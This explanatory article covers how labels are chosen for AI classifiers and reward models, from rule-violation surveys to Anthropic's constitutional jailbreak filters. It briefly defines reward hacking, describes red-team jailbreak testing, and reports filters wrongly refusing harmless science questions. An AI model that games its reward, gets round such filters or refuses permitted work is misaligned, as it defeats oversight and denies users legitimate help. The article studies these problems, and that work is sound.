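# Training AI on what a careful reviewer would uphold rather than on literal rule violations

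## What is the difference between breaking a rule and failing a review?

Many AI systems either judge things or learn from judgements. A content filter decides whether a message violates a platform's policy, and a chatbot improves because people or other models have scored its earlier answers. Both depend on examples that somebody has labelled with verdicts. A verdict can record that an act met the literal conditions of a written rule, or that a careful reviewer, looking at the whole case, would uphold a finding of violation. The two usually agree. When they disagree, a model trained on one will behave differently from a model trained on the other, and people tend to contest these cases.

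### Labels, classifiers and rewards

A label is the answer attached to a training example. Google's *Supervised Learning* defines it as the value "we want the model to predict". In the training data for a content filter, each example is a message labelled "violation" or "no violation". Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, and the model can then sort messages that nobody has labelled. A model that sorts things into categories is called a classifier. Most classifiers first compute a probability, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a message counts as a violation. The model learns to identify violations only from the labels, so if the labels are systematically wrong, a well-trained classifier will be wrong in the same way.

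Reinforcement learning can train a language model without reference answers. The model answers a prompt, the answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Sometimes a short program can check the answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the first letter of each sentence, but not whether the poem is good.

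For that, developers train a reward model, which predicts how a reviewer would rate an answer. In the usual recipe people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r₁ and r₂, and training fits the scores so that

P(person prefers answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so they rank answers against each other but don't show whether any of them is acceptable. The developers then use the score as the reward for training the language model itself, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because the score is a proxy, training can raise it without improving the quality its designers wanted it to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

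### The two labels, written out

Suppose a rule lists conditions, any one of which is enough for a violation. Write x for the case, and let f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on equal 1 when the corresponding condition holds and 0 when it does not. The breach label is

B(x) = 1 if f₁(x) = 1 or f₂(x) = 1 or … or fₖ(x) = 1; otherwise B(x) = 0.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, built labels this way. One of their fictional rules was a pet code for an apartment building, which a dog breaks if it is large, poorly groomed or looks aggressive. Labellers looked at a photograph and answered a yes-or-no question about each feature, without seeing the code. An if-then rule then counted any "yes" as a violation, so no person decided whether the dog broke the code.

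The endorsement label puts that decision at the centre:

E(x) = P(R upholds a finding of violation | x, the rule, the record).

The vertical bar means "given". R is the reviewer, which may be a person, a panel, a court or another model. The record is everything the reviewer sees besides the rule, such as photographs, an explanation from the accused or the history of the dispute. The label is a probability because reviewers disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier judgments. The simplest way to estimate it is to ask several people and take the share who say yes. Balagopalan and colleagues did this with a separate group of labellers, who read the pet code and said directly whether each dog violated it. With 20 labellers per photograph, 15 votes for a violation give a label of 0.75. These labellers were giving a first verdict, not reviewing someone else's, but the label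 has the same form. The two procedures should be equivalent in principle, but they produced different labels for the same photographs.

The breach label also depends on human judgement. Labellers have to decide how large a dog must be to count as large, and they disagree about that too. The two labels differ in the question people are asked and in whether a formula or a person combines the facts into a verdict.

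The endorsement label has no meaning until someone specifies the reviewer, R. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, a study by Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues of how people apply rules, opens with an Irish court case that illustrates this. Irish law requires an applicant for citizenship to have had a year's "continuous residence" immediately before applying. In *Jones v. Minister for Justice & Equality* (2019), the High Court read this as unbroken physical presence, so that a single day trip abroad would disqualify the applicant. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading as "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel. Under the same statute, an applicant who had spent one day in London would fail before the High Court and pass before the Court of Appeal. Both courts are reviewers, but labels taken from one as literal as the High Court will look much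 like breach labels.

### A rule against shoes

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, use a household rule to show how a rule's wording can diverge from its purpose. John wants to keep his flat clean, so he hangs a sign on the front door forbidding shoes inside, and four visitors then arrive.

| Visitor | Breaks the text? | Defeats the purpose? | Breach label | Verdict of a reviewer who goes by purpose | People who found a violation in cases of this type |
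|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty boots | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 93% |
| Clean bare feet | No | No | 0 | 0 | 4% |
| Brand-new shoes | Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 62% |
| Muddy bare feet | No | Yes | 0 | 1 | 22% |

The choice of label makes no difference for the boots and the clean feet, but it matters for the new shoes and the muddy feet. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls the new shoes a case of overinclusion, because the rule's text covers conduct that does no harm, and the muddy feet a case of underinclusion, because the text omits conduct that does harm.

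The last column comes from an experiment in which Struchiner and colleagues asked 200 volunteers, about half of them with some legal training, whether somebody had broken a rule. The percentages are averages over the shoe rule and three others, about cars in a park, sleeping on station benches and smartphones in class. Read as endorsement labels, they differ from the breach label by only 7 percentage points for boots and 4 for clean feet, but by 38 for new shoes and 22 for muddy feet. So ordinary people, on average, give weight to both a rule's text and its purpose, and lean towards the text. The lean may be somewhat stronger than 62% suggests, because the harmless "car" in the park scenario was a child's toy, and most participants did not think the text covered it.

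If a dataset labels each item by majority vote, 62% becomes a violation and 22% becomes no violation, so the endorsement label matches the breach label in all four rows. The disagreement is preserved only if the label keeps the percentage, which it often doesn't. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that many large datasets hold only a handful of labels per item, and Lambert describes early chatbot projects that collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary choice for training.

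The answer also depends on exactly what the reviewer is asked. A reviewer may think the visitor in new shoes broke the rule and still see no reason to turn her away. Upholding a finding and upholding a penalty are separate decisions, so labels in a dataset that mixes them will be hard to interpret.

John's rule may still be a good one. Rules usually name a type of action because types are easy to recognise, but the type is only correlated with the harm. A law against drinking and driving covers some drivers who endanger nobody and misses some sober ones who are dangerous. John could ban dirt instead of shoes, but then he would have to inspect every foot at the door, and his guests would find it harder to know in advance what he would accept. Legal philosophers have argued over how to balance a rule's wording against its purpose at least since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated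 a rule against vehicles in a park. Hart thought the wording settles the clear cases. Fuller asked whether the rule would forbid mounting a wartime truck on a pedestal there as a memorial, and held that nobody could answer without knowing what the rule was for.

Training a model on endorsement labels could leave fewer loopholes for behaviour that defeats a rule's purpose without breaking its wording, and penalise fewer people for harmless technical violations. However, the model may also learn the reviewer's faults.

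### What the reviewer decided, would decide, and ought to decide

How serious that worry is depends on whether the label is supposed to capture what the reviewer decided, what the reviewer would decide with more time and information, or what the right decision was. Suppose John, in a hurry, sees shoes and sends the visitor home. If she had shown him the receipt, he would have let her in. But more information doesn't guarantee the right decision. If John disliked her, for instance, he might still wrongly send her home after seeing the receipt.

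Judgments, moderators' logged actions and clicks on one of two answers record what reviewers actually decided. Such data are comparatively cheap to collect, but they reflect any haste or lack of information in the original decisions. A recorded choice also doesn't prove that the choice was correct. Lambert notes that the preferred answer in a training pair is often not correct in any absolute sense, since it was only better than the alternative and both may have been wrong.

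Nobody can look up what a reviewer would decide under better conditions, so researchers have to create those conditions or estimate their effect. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting judgements in settings designed to limit bias instead of copying historical decisions, even though it costs far more.

Flanagan and colleagues had some participants judge rule violations under time pressure and others after a forced delay. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026), which later tested AI models on the same cases, reports that the first group had four seconds to answer and the second had to wait fifteen. The participants who waited gave more weight to the rule's text and less to its purpose, although one might expect a careful reviewer to look past the letter of the rule. Fifteen seconds is not judicial deliberation, and the Irish Court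 of Appeal, with much longer to think, moved away from the text. Still, a developer who wants considered verdicts as labels cannot assume that quick verdicts are noisy versions of them.

What is right may differ from both, because a reviewer's verdict also reflects the reviewer's own morals. In another experiment, Flanagan and colleagues gave 127 law students rules with either a decent purpose or a wicked one. In one scenario, a nuclear plant admits only trained personnel to its control room, either to keep the place safe or to hide inhumane research on radiation. Across the scenarios, defeating a decent purpose raised the students' ratings of violation by about two points on a seven-point scale. Defeating a wicked purpose raised them by about a third of a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The students were apparently not just working out what the rule-maker wanted. Most readers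 will sympathise with them here, but a reviewer with worse values would apply those in the same way. Whether an endorsement label records a past decision or estimates a considered one, it tracks what is right only as far as the reviewer does.

### Four places to get labels

Four approaches to training and prediction take their labels from quite different places.

A constitution-based classifier starts from a constitution, a set of principles or categories written in ordinary language, which a language model uses to produce labelled examples. The labels therefore depend on the model's reading of the constitution as well as on its wording, and that reading need not be literal. Nunes and colleagues tested 13 language models on cases like John's and found that the models' judgments depended on both text and purpose, roughly as people's do. However, the models' answers varied less than people's,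 even after the researchers adjusted the randomness of several models to match the human spread, so repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from many people.

In rubric grading, someone writes a list of weighted criteria for a single task, a grader (usually a model) marks each as met or not met, and the total becomes the reward. These marks are similar in form to breach labels, but deciding whether a response meets a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly" still requires judgement.

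In recursive reward modelling, developers train helper models from human feedback. People use these helpers to evaluate work they could not check alone, and their evaluations train the next round of models. The aim is to find out what a reviewer would decide with better information.

In legal outcome prediction, a model learns from past decisions to forecast how a court or appeal body will rule, using what was known before the ruling. The idea predates computers, and the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the law itself as a prediction of what courts will do. The model's training labels record what the courts decided, including their mistakes.

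## Do people answer the two questions differently?

The dogs in the pet code got different labels depending on whether people described them or judged them. Balagopalan and colleagues made the same comparison with three other invented codes. In all four, people who gave the verdict themselves found fewer violations than a formula did when applied to other people's answers about the facts.

### Four invented codes

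Besides the pet code, the researchers wrote a dress code, a school meal policy and guidelines for an online forum, modelled on real rules of each kind. Each has three disqualifying features.

| Code | Features that break it | Average gap, ignoring direction | Average excess of violations from factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | About 10 points | Under 8 points |
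| Meal | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Pet | Large; poorly groomed; looks aggressive | About 20 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Comment | Negative about race, religion or similar traits; threatening; obscene | About 10 points | Under 8 points |

Each code had its own set of 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people answered each kind of question about every item. Those who gave verdicts then ticked the features that justified their answer. The researchers call the labels computed from factual answers "descriptive" and the direct verdicts "normative". They recruited 3,373 people in all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

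The column that ignores direction makes the effect look larger than it is. With only 20 people per group, some gap would appear even if the question made no difference. If opinion on an object is evenly split, two random groups will differ by about 13 points on average, so the 10 points for clothing and comments are partly noise. The last column is more reliable, because chance differences in opposite directions cancel out over 2,000 objects. For meals and pets, the gap in the last column is nearly as large as the gap that ignores direction, so almost all the disagreement ran one way.

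Gaps of this size can change the final label. Suppose 12 of 20 people say that a dog is large and nobody ticks anything else. The formula counts 12 violations, so the descriptive label is 0.60. Of the 20 people who read the code, only 8 say that the dog violates it, so the normative label is 0.40. If the landlord treats anything above 50% as a violation, the dog has to leave under the descriptive label but can stay under the normative one. With a threshold of 30% or 70%, the two labels would give the same result for this dog but different results for other dogs. The researchers found that the difference persisted across a range of plausible thresholds.

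They also tested whether each object's two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain. This was true of 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. The dog in the example would not count, because a split of 12 against 8 could easily be luck. Near the middle of the scale, an object needs a gap of about seven people to pass the test, so the test misses many objects whose label flips. The test can also find a difference by chance in up to 5% of objects, so chance alone could explain the 3.5% for comments. The evidence of a difference for comments comes from the average over the whole set.

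The gap was generally widest where the facts were debatable. For example, few people will argue about whether a suit breaks a dress code, but they may well argue about a skirt of middling length. The researchers called an object contentious if at least 20% of its descriptive labels disagreed with the rest. Among contentious meals, the share whose labels differed significantly between the two questions rose to 63%.

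### Could something simpler explain the gap?

The formula might inflate the number of violations. If 10% of people mistakenly answered "yes" to each of the three factual questions, independently, 27% of people (1 − 0.9³) would make at least one such mistake, and the formula would record a violation for each of them. However, the people who gave verdicts also reported which features were present, and they reported 11 of the 12 less often than the people who answered only factual questions. So the groups disagreed about the facts as well as the outcome.

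People who had just said "no violation" may have avoided ticking features to stay consistent. To check whether order mattered, the researchers had some people assess the facts before giving a verdict, and the verdicts did not change significantly. Asking some people whether objects complied with the code, instead of whether they violated it, made no significant difference either. Both checks used only a subset of the objects.

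Missing context could also have explained the difference. An outfit that seems to show a lot of skin at the office may not seem that way at a party, and only the people who read the code knew the setting. The researchers therefore asked a third group the factual questions with the setting added, such as whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, or whether a dog would be out of place in a small indoor space. This group's labels still differed from the direct verdicts in all four categories. For meals and pets, where the gap was largest, the added context did not significantly change the factual answers.

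### The benefit of the doubt

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the accused the benefit of the doubt. A wrong answer to a factual question misdescribes a photograph, whereas a wrong finding of violation may harm someone. Standard decision theory shows how this could produce the gap. Let p be a person's confidence that the dog is large, C₁ the cost of wrongly finding a violation and C₂ the cost of missing a real one. Finding a violation has an expected cost of (1 − p)C₁, and finding none has an expected cost of pC₂. The person should find a violation only if

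p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂).

When the two mistakes are equally bad, a person needs to be more than 50% confident to make a finding. When a wrongful finding is twice as bad as the other mistake, they need to be more than 67% confident. If 12 of 20 people are more than 50% confident that the dog is large, but 4 of those 12 are less than 67% confident, the number of findings drops from 12 to 8 even though nobody has changed their view of the dog's size.

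This would explain why the gap tends to grow with uncertainty, since a higher bar makes no difference to someone who is sure. But the researchers did not test it directly, and Balagopalan told Zewe in *Study*, an MIT news article, that it was one hypothesis. If it is right, reviewers could sometimes be stricter than a checklist. A reviewer deciding whether a chemical plant is safe to open may think missing a fault is far worse than a false alarm. The bar would then fall below 50%, and direct verdicts would contain more violations than the factual answers.

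One reason to settle the facts first and then apply the rule mechanically is to protect against prejudiced reviewers. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that prejudice is an unlikely explanation for the gap they found, because it was largest for meals and dogs. They also point out that human institutions often work in the opposite order. Juries usually return a verdict without reporting separate findings of fact, and US Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of them writes out the reasons. They leave open which order is correct.

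### What a model learns from the factual answers

The researchers then trained models to predict violations, using either descriptive or normative labels, and tested all of them against normative labels on new objects. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for photographs and ALBERT, a small language model, for comments. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and produced more false positives, classifying objects as violations when the people who gave verdicts had not.

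As expected, models did better when their training and test labels came from the same question. On average, training on descriptive instead of normative labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20 to 40% noise to the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to a larger language model, BERT, while keeping descriptive labels improved accuracy by 2.1%, whereas keeping the smaller model and switching to normative labels improved it by 5.5%. But results on the comments varied considerably between training runs, and not every comparison was statistically significant. All these models are small by 2026 standards, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

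Developers already use factual labels to build systems that judge violations. Balagopalan and colleagues found examples in a system that checks clothing on construction sites, in filters for toxic comments and in software that supervises online exams. They suspect that the practice is standard, though companies disclose too little to prove it. They recommend that developers publish the exact question they ask labellers, and that anyone who uses a model to judge violations at least test it against direct verdicts from the setting where it will be used. Zewe reports that the researchers also want to try training a model on factual labels first and then on a small number of verdicts, which would be much cheaper than collecting verdicts for everything.

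Calling the extra violations "false" positives assumes that the direct verdicts are right. That makes sense if the aim is to reproduce human judgement, but the experiment does not show that the verdicts were correct. They came from online workers who judged one photograph or comment after another under three-part rules. The workers did not hear from the dog's owner, discuss the case with a colleague or review an earlier decision. The researchers also left out features that require expert knowledge or a judgement about someone's intentions, and they chose objects in which at least one feature was arguably present. The results are good evidence that people do not judge violations as if applying a checklist, but they provide little evidence on whether an expert reviewer would judge better. According to Zewe, the team hopes to repeat the study with expert labellers such as doctors or lawyers.

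### How much guidance labellers get

Labellers' answers also depend on how much guidance they receive. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement within each group using kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful reached 0.20. The other two groups were asked whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The one given only a short definition did no better, at 0.15, while the one given detailed guidelines reached 0.78.

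A short rule seems to leave people relying on their own views, even when they are told to apply a standard. Detailed guidelines can fix that, but 20 people can consistently apply a bad guideline, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. Röttger and colleagues argue that developers should decide before collecting data whether they want to survey opinions or apply one standard, because data collected without that decision is not well suited to either purpose.

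The term "descriptive" can be confusing here because Röttger and colleagues use it for labels that record personal opinions, not for answers to factual questions. Balagopalan and colleagues regard all of these hate speech labels as factual in their own sense, although asking whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech is close to asking for a verdict.

### When nobody disputes the facts

People can also decline to find a violation when the facts are clear. Struchiner and colleagues told 272 volunteers about a restaurant that bans dogs to keep them from bothering customers, then described various visitors.

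| Visitor | Is it a dog? (1 to 7) | Does it bother customers? (1 to 7) | People who found a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved dog | 6.3 | 4.9 | 96% |
| Quiet dog, easily mistaken for a toy | 6.1 | 2.6 | 90% |
| Guide dog | 6.5 | 2.5 | 48% |
| Robot dog | 2.3 | 4.6 | 27% |
| Cat | 1.7 | 3.8 | 23% |

Participants were more certain that the guide dog was a dog than they were about any other visitor, yet about half said it didn't break the rule. Its harmlessness can't be the whole reason, because the quiet dog bothered customers about as little and 90% of participants still said it broke the rule. Presumably they also considered that the guide dog's owner needs it. A checklist covering both the rule's text and its stated purpose would give the two dogs almost identical scores, and so would a model trained on that checklist.

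The verdict can also change with the other questions on the form. In a later experiment, Struchiner and colleagues gave 364 people cases like those of the new shoes and the muddy feet, and asked how far they agreed that the visitor broke the rule. On a seven-point scale, harmless breaches of the text scored 3.46 and harmful conduct outside the text scored 3.54, so people did not favour the text. Among participants who were also asked whether the visitor was morally to blame, harmless breaches of the text scored higher, at 4.58, while harmful conduct outside the text scored about the same, at 3.45. The researchers think that once people can say separately that someone did nothing wrong, they take the question about the rule to be about its wording. Adding a separate question about the wording had no significant effect.

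The figures of 62% for new shoes and 22% for muddy feet came from a survey that also asked separately about a rule's text and its purpose, so they may overstate how literally people read rules when they only give a verdict. Similarly, a labelling form with separate boxes for "harmful" and "violates the policy" will probably get more literal answers in the policy box than a form that asks only about the policy.

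### Why agreement favours the text

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) is a much larger study, with surveys and experiments on 5,794 people in total, including a comparison of 15 countries. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the scenarios, a law that punishes any driver whose breath shows a trace of alcohol. The law's text covers a harmless driver who has used mouthwash but not a dangerous one who has taken ecstasy. Both text and purpose affected people's verdicts, but the text usually counted for more. The size of the difference varied between countries because people's moral views of the act influenced their verdicts to different degrees.

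Part of the reason may be that the text makes it easier to agree. In one experiment, giving pairs of players an incentive to reach the same verdict without communicating made them stick more closely to the literal rule. Two people may not know each other's views on driving after using mouthwash, but both can read the law and each knows the other can, so its wording is an obvious basis for agreement. This is useful in a society where people disagree about morals, and it helps explain why lawyers and officials might favour the text even when they dislike the result.

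Labelling projects often create a similar incentive, because many treat agreement between labellers as a sign of quality. A labeller who suspects that disagreement will count against them has a reason to guess what others will say. Hannikainen's result suggests that this would push verdicts towards the rule's text, so a developer who asks for holistic judgements could get something close to breach labels. Choosing experts as reviewers may have a similar effect. Legal experts in the study were more inclined than laypeople to set aside their moral view of the act, though they were answering a survey rather than deciding real cases.

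### Do language models give the same verdicts?

Language models increasingly produce the labels, so it matters whether their verdicts resemble people's for the right reasons. A model might have memorised published experiments. To test this, Nunes and colleagues wrote new versions of the old cases after the models' training data had been collected. In the restaurant scenario, a squawking parrot replaced a naughty monkey. They gave either the old or the new versions to 115 people and to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

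People gave the rule's text slightly less weight in the new cases than in the old ones, though the researchers had expected no difference. Breaking the text raised people's ratings of violation by 3.08 points on a seven-point scale in the old cases and by 2.78 in the new. All four models shifted in the same direction as people, and they could not have memorised this pattern because nobody had observed it before.

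Four newer and cheaper models gave similar results, even when the researchers reworded the instructions or reversed the rating scale. Across these versions, the correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was typically about 0.91 and never below 0.77. A high correlation means that models and people rank the cases similarly, but a model could still be harsher than people on every case, and with a fixed threshold it would then find too many violations.

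More reasoning did not make the models answer more like people who had taken longer to think. Nunes and colleagues tested five models at low, medium and high reasoning settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. Three of them, including GPT-5.5, showed no detectable change. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the rule's text less weight at higher settings, whereas people who had to wait before answering gave it more. Developers therefore can't assume that a higher reasoning setting will bring a model's verdicts closer to those of a person who has thought the case over.

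These experiments asked the models only for verdicts. It is still an open question whether models, like Balagopalan's labellers, would also report fewer incriminating facts when told that a verdict depends on those facts.

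## Where do the labels come from in a classifier trained on a constitution?

In January 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a content filter trained mostly on examples generated by language models. The models worked from a constitution that lists topics to block and topics to allow. Tracing an example from that list to the finished filter shows how much of its label comes from the constitution and how much comes from anyone judging the example.

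Anthropic first used constitutions to shape a chatbot's own behaviour. In Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues published in 2022, a chatbot criticised its own answers using written principles and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. A model then picked the better of two answers according to a principle, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices. The 2025 constitution instead defines what a separate classifier should block.

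### From a list of topics to labelled examples

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop people from getting a chatbot's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They worried most about universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Their system uses one classifier to check what the user writes and another to check what the chatbot writes.

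The published constitution covers chemical weapons. Its harmful section lists acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on them. The harmless section is much longer and includes ordinary chemistry, such as cleaning products and school experiments, and unrelated topics such as gardening. It also includes harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier screens only for chemical weapons. Some harmless entries, such as purifying natural gas, share words with the harmful ones, presumably so that the classifier cannot rely on single words.

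A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out any refusals. The researchers translate, paraphrase and otherwise vary the examples, trying to preserve their meaning, so that the classifier is trained on many forms of the same request. They also add harmless conversations collected from contractors.

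| Training data | Source of the label |
|---|---|
| Generated questions | The category the model had to write about |
| Generated answers | The instruction to write a harmful or a harmless answer |
| Translated and reworded versions | The label of the original |
| Contractors' conversations | The assumption that the whole pool is harmless |

The researchers withheld some details for security reasons, but the procedure they describe doesn't require a person to read any example and decide whether it is harmful. The rule comes first and a model writes a case to fit it, which reverses the order used for the pet code. The resulting label is close to a breach label, except that nobody checks whether the conditions hold.

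People choose the categories and revise the list after seeing what the classifier gets wrong, so they judge kinds of request rather than individual requests. The generating model writes the examples from its own idea of what each category looks like, and an example keeps its label even if it is unclear. This caused trouble at least once, when an early version of the system also trained on automatically generated attacks and "benign" counterparts to them. The researchers dropped this data from a later version because the benign examples were too similar to the harmful categories.

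The classifier's performance also depends on the model it is trained from. Sharma and colleagues got the best results from models with no prior safety training. Models already trained to be harmless did worse, probably because that training had given them a different standard of harm from the constitution's. For instance, such a model might classify any discussion of explosives as harmful when the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

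The input classifier also reads each conversation inside a fixed set of instructions, which mix literal rules with appeals to judgement. One rule requires it to flag any attempt to communicate in code, whatever the content, so the rule deliberately covers harmless messages too. The same instructions ask for the classifier's "best judgment" and say not to be "too overzealous".

### Scoring an answer before it is finished

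Chatbots display their answers as they write them, so the output classifier cannot wait for the end. It gives a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word, and the system cuts the answer off if a score passes the threshold. The training label, however, applies to the whole answer. Let y be 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let pₖ be the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, of the probability that y is 1. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

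The loss is L = λ · L_next + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ), where k runs from 1 to T and BCE(y, p) = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. With an estimate of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11 if the answer is labelled harmful and 2.3 if it is labelled harmless. L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the classifier from drifting too far from ordinary language modelling, and λ sets its weight.

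Every opening therefore gets the label of the answer it belongs to, even if the opening itself is harmless. The score estimates how likely the full answer is to be labeled harmful, not whether the words so far are harmful. If half the answers that begin with a certain sentence end up harmful, the best estimate after that sentence is 50%.

The system cannot take back a decision to cut off an answer, so during training the researchers replace the current score with the highest score so far. A single false alarm in the middle of a harmless answer is then penalized at every later token. Using the highest score from the start could make training unstable, so they phase it in over the first three-quarters of the run.

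### What a list of permitted topics does

Sharma and colleagues tested the harmless half of the constitution by removing the examples generated from it while keeping the general pool of harmless conversations. Including the examples improved the detection of harmful requests by over 40%. They help because they allow a lower threshold for refusing requests. The researchers first decide how many false refusals they will tolerate, then choose the threshold that catches the most attacks within that limit. A classifier trained without harmless questions close to the boundary gives many of them high scores. To avoid refusing them, the developer has to raise the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through.

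The improvement can also be used to reduce false refusals. In early experiments, the researchers found topics that one version of the classifier refused too often, added them to the harmless list and retrained, which reduced the errors. Removing any one of the three groups (ordinary chemistry, harmful requests outside chemistry, and unrelated topics) worsened performance, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers.

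The limit on false refusals is not in the constitution. For the chemical weapons classifier, the false refusal rate could rise by at most half a percentage point on one set of multi-turn conversations, with looser limits on two other sets. The limit determines how confident the system must be before it blocks a request, as the costs C₁ and C₂ do in the dog example, so two developers with the same constitution but different limits would block different requests.

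### How well the filter works

The researchers first built a prototype and paid people to attack it. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a strategy that got answers to all ten in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. A later classifier for the same subject area refused about 1.7%, after changes that included a longer harmless list, more training data and new thresholds. These changes were made together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the longer list alone.

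The better-known figures come from automated tests of the chemical weapons classifier, which guarded a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against kinds of jailbreak attempts left out of the classifier's training. The guarded system refused over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals on 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the system needed 23.7% more computation. The trained classifiers also outperformed a larger model given only written instructions, or instructions and 32 examples, and they took less computation to run.

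These results show that the classifier blocks what its designers meant it to block, but they are weaker evidence that a careful reviewer would agree with it in difficult cases. Language models did the grading using lists of expected content, and the researchers concede that these lists sometimes failed to separate general knowledge from practical help. The 0.38-point figure includes all additional refusals, even any that a reviewer would have upheld.

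The classifiers' decisions differ most clearly from a sensible reviewer's on exam questions. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. A chemist would presumably have allowed nearly all of them. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, so the researchers think the problem is a lack of expertise rather than a fault in the approach.

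### The 2026 successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed the classifier's input and how much compute it uses. It replaced the output classifier, which evaluated the chatbot's answer without the question, with an exchange classifier that evaluates both together. In the terms used for endorsement labels, the exchange classifier has a fuller record, which matters because an answer can look innocent alone but harmful next to the question.

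This made the system about 50% more expensive. To save money, the researchers had a cheap classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first classifier in the final system is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal activity. The chatbot has already computed that activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides the outcome.

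| System | Computing cost compared with the older design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. The final system uses about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 system, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture can explain little of that fall. There is also only weak evidence that the final system is safer. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and at the two-stage system's rate they would have found 1.7 on average. Still,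 in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody found a strategy that got the system to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

The researchers trained the probe on probabilities from another constitutional classifier instead of the original yes-or-no labels, so its labels are even further removed from any human verdict. These probabilities measure the classifier's confidence, not how many people would uphold the finding. The yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

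Cunningham and colleagues also dealt with the innocent openings of harmful answers. They average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weight the penalty at each point by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ),

where zₜ is the averaged score, positive when the probe leans towards "harmful", and the sum runs over all points in the exchange. The constant τ controls how sharply the weights differ, and the researchers set it to 1. A point with a score of −4 then gets about 3,000 times less weight than one with a score of 4. The probe can call the opening harmless at almost no cost, provided that it recognises the harm when it comes. Meanwhile a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty. The label still covers the whole exchange, but the probe has to work out for itself where the harm begins.

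### Definitions that leave nothing to the labeller

If a constitution is only a short list of categories, the model that interprets it has to decide much of what each category covers. Berlin and Swanda (2026), researchers at Cisco, tried to remove that freedom in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* by writing a separate constitution for each category of harmful content. The one for harassment runs to over 300 lines, with exclusions, worked examples and rulings on borderline cases. A conversation counts as harassment only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour. A language model reads the whole document each time it labels a conversation.

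This label still records whether a rule was broken, but the rule is elaborate and draws on verdicts about individual cases. When a person sees a wrong result, they explain the mistake, for example by saying that a message was only professional criticism. An AI system then drafts a change to the text for them to approve, so that their ruling applies to every later case. The researchers also run models from different companies on the same conversations and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the text has a gap.

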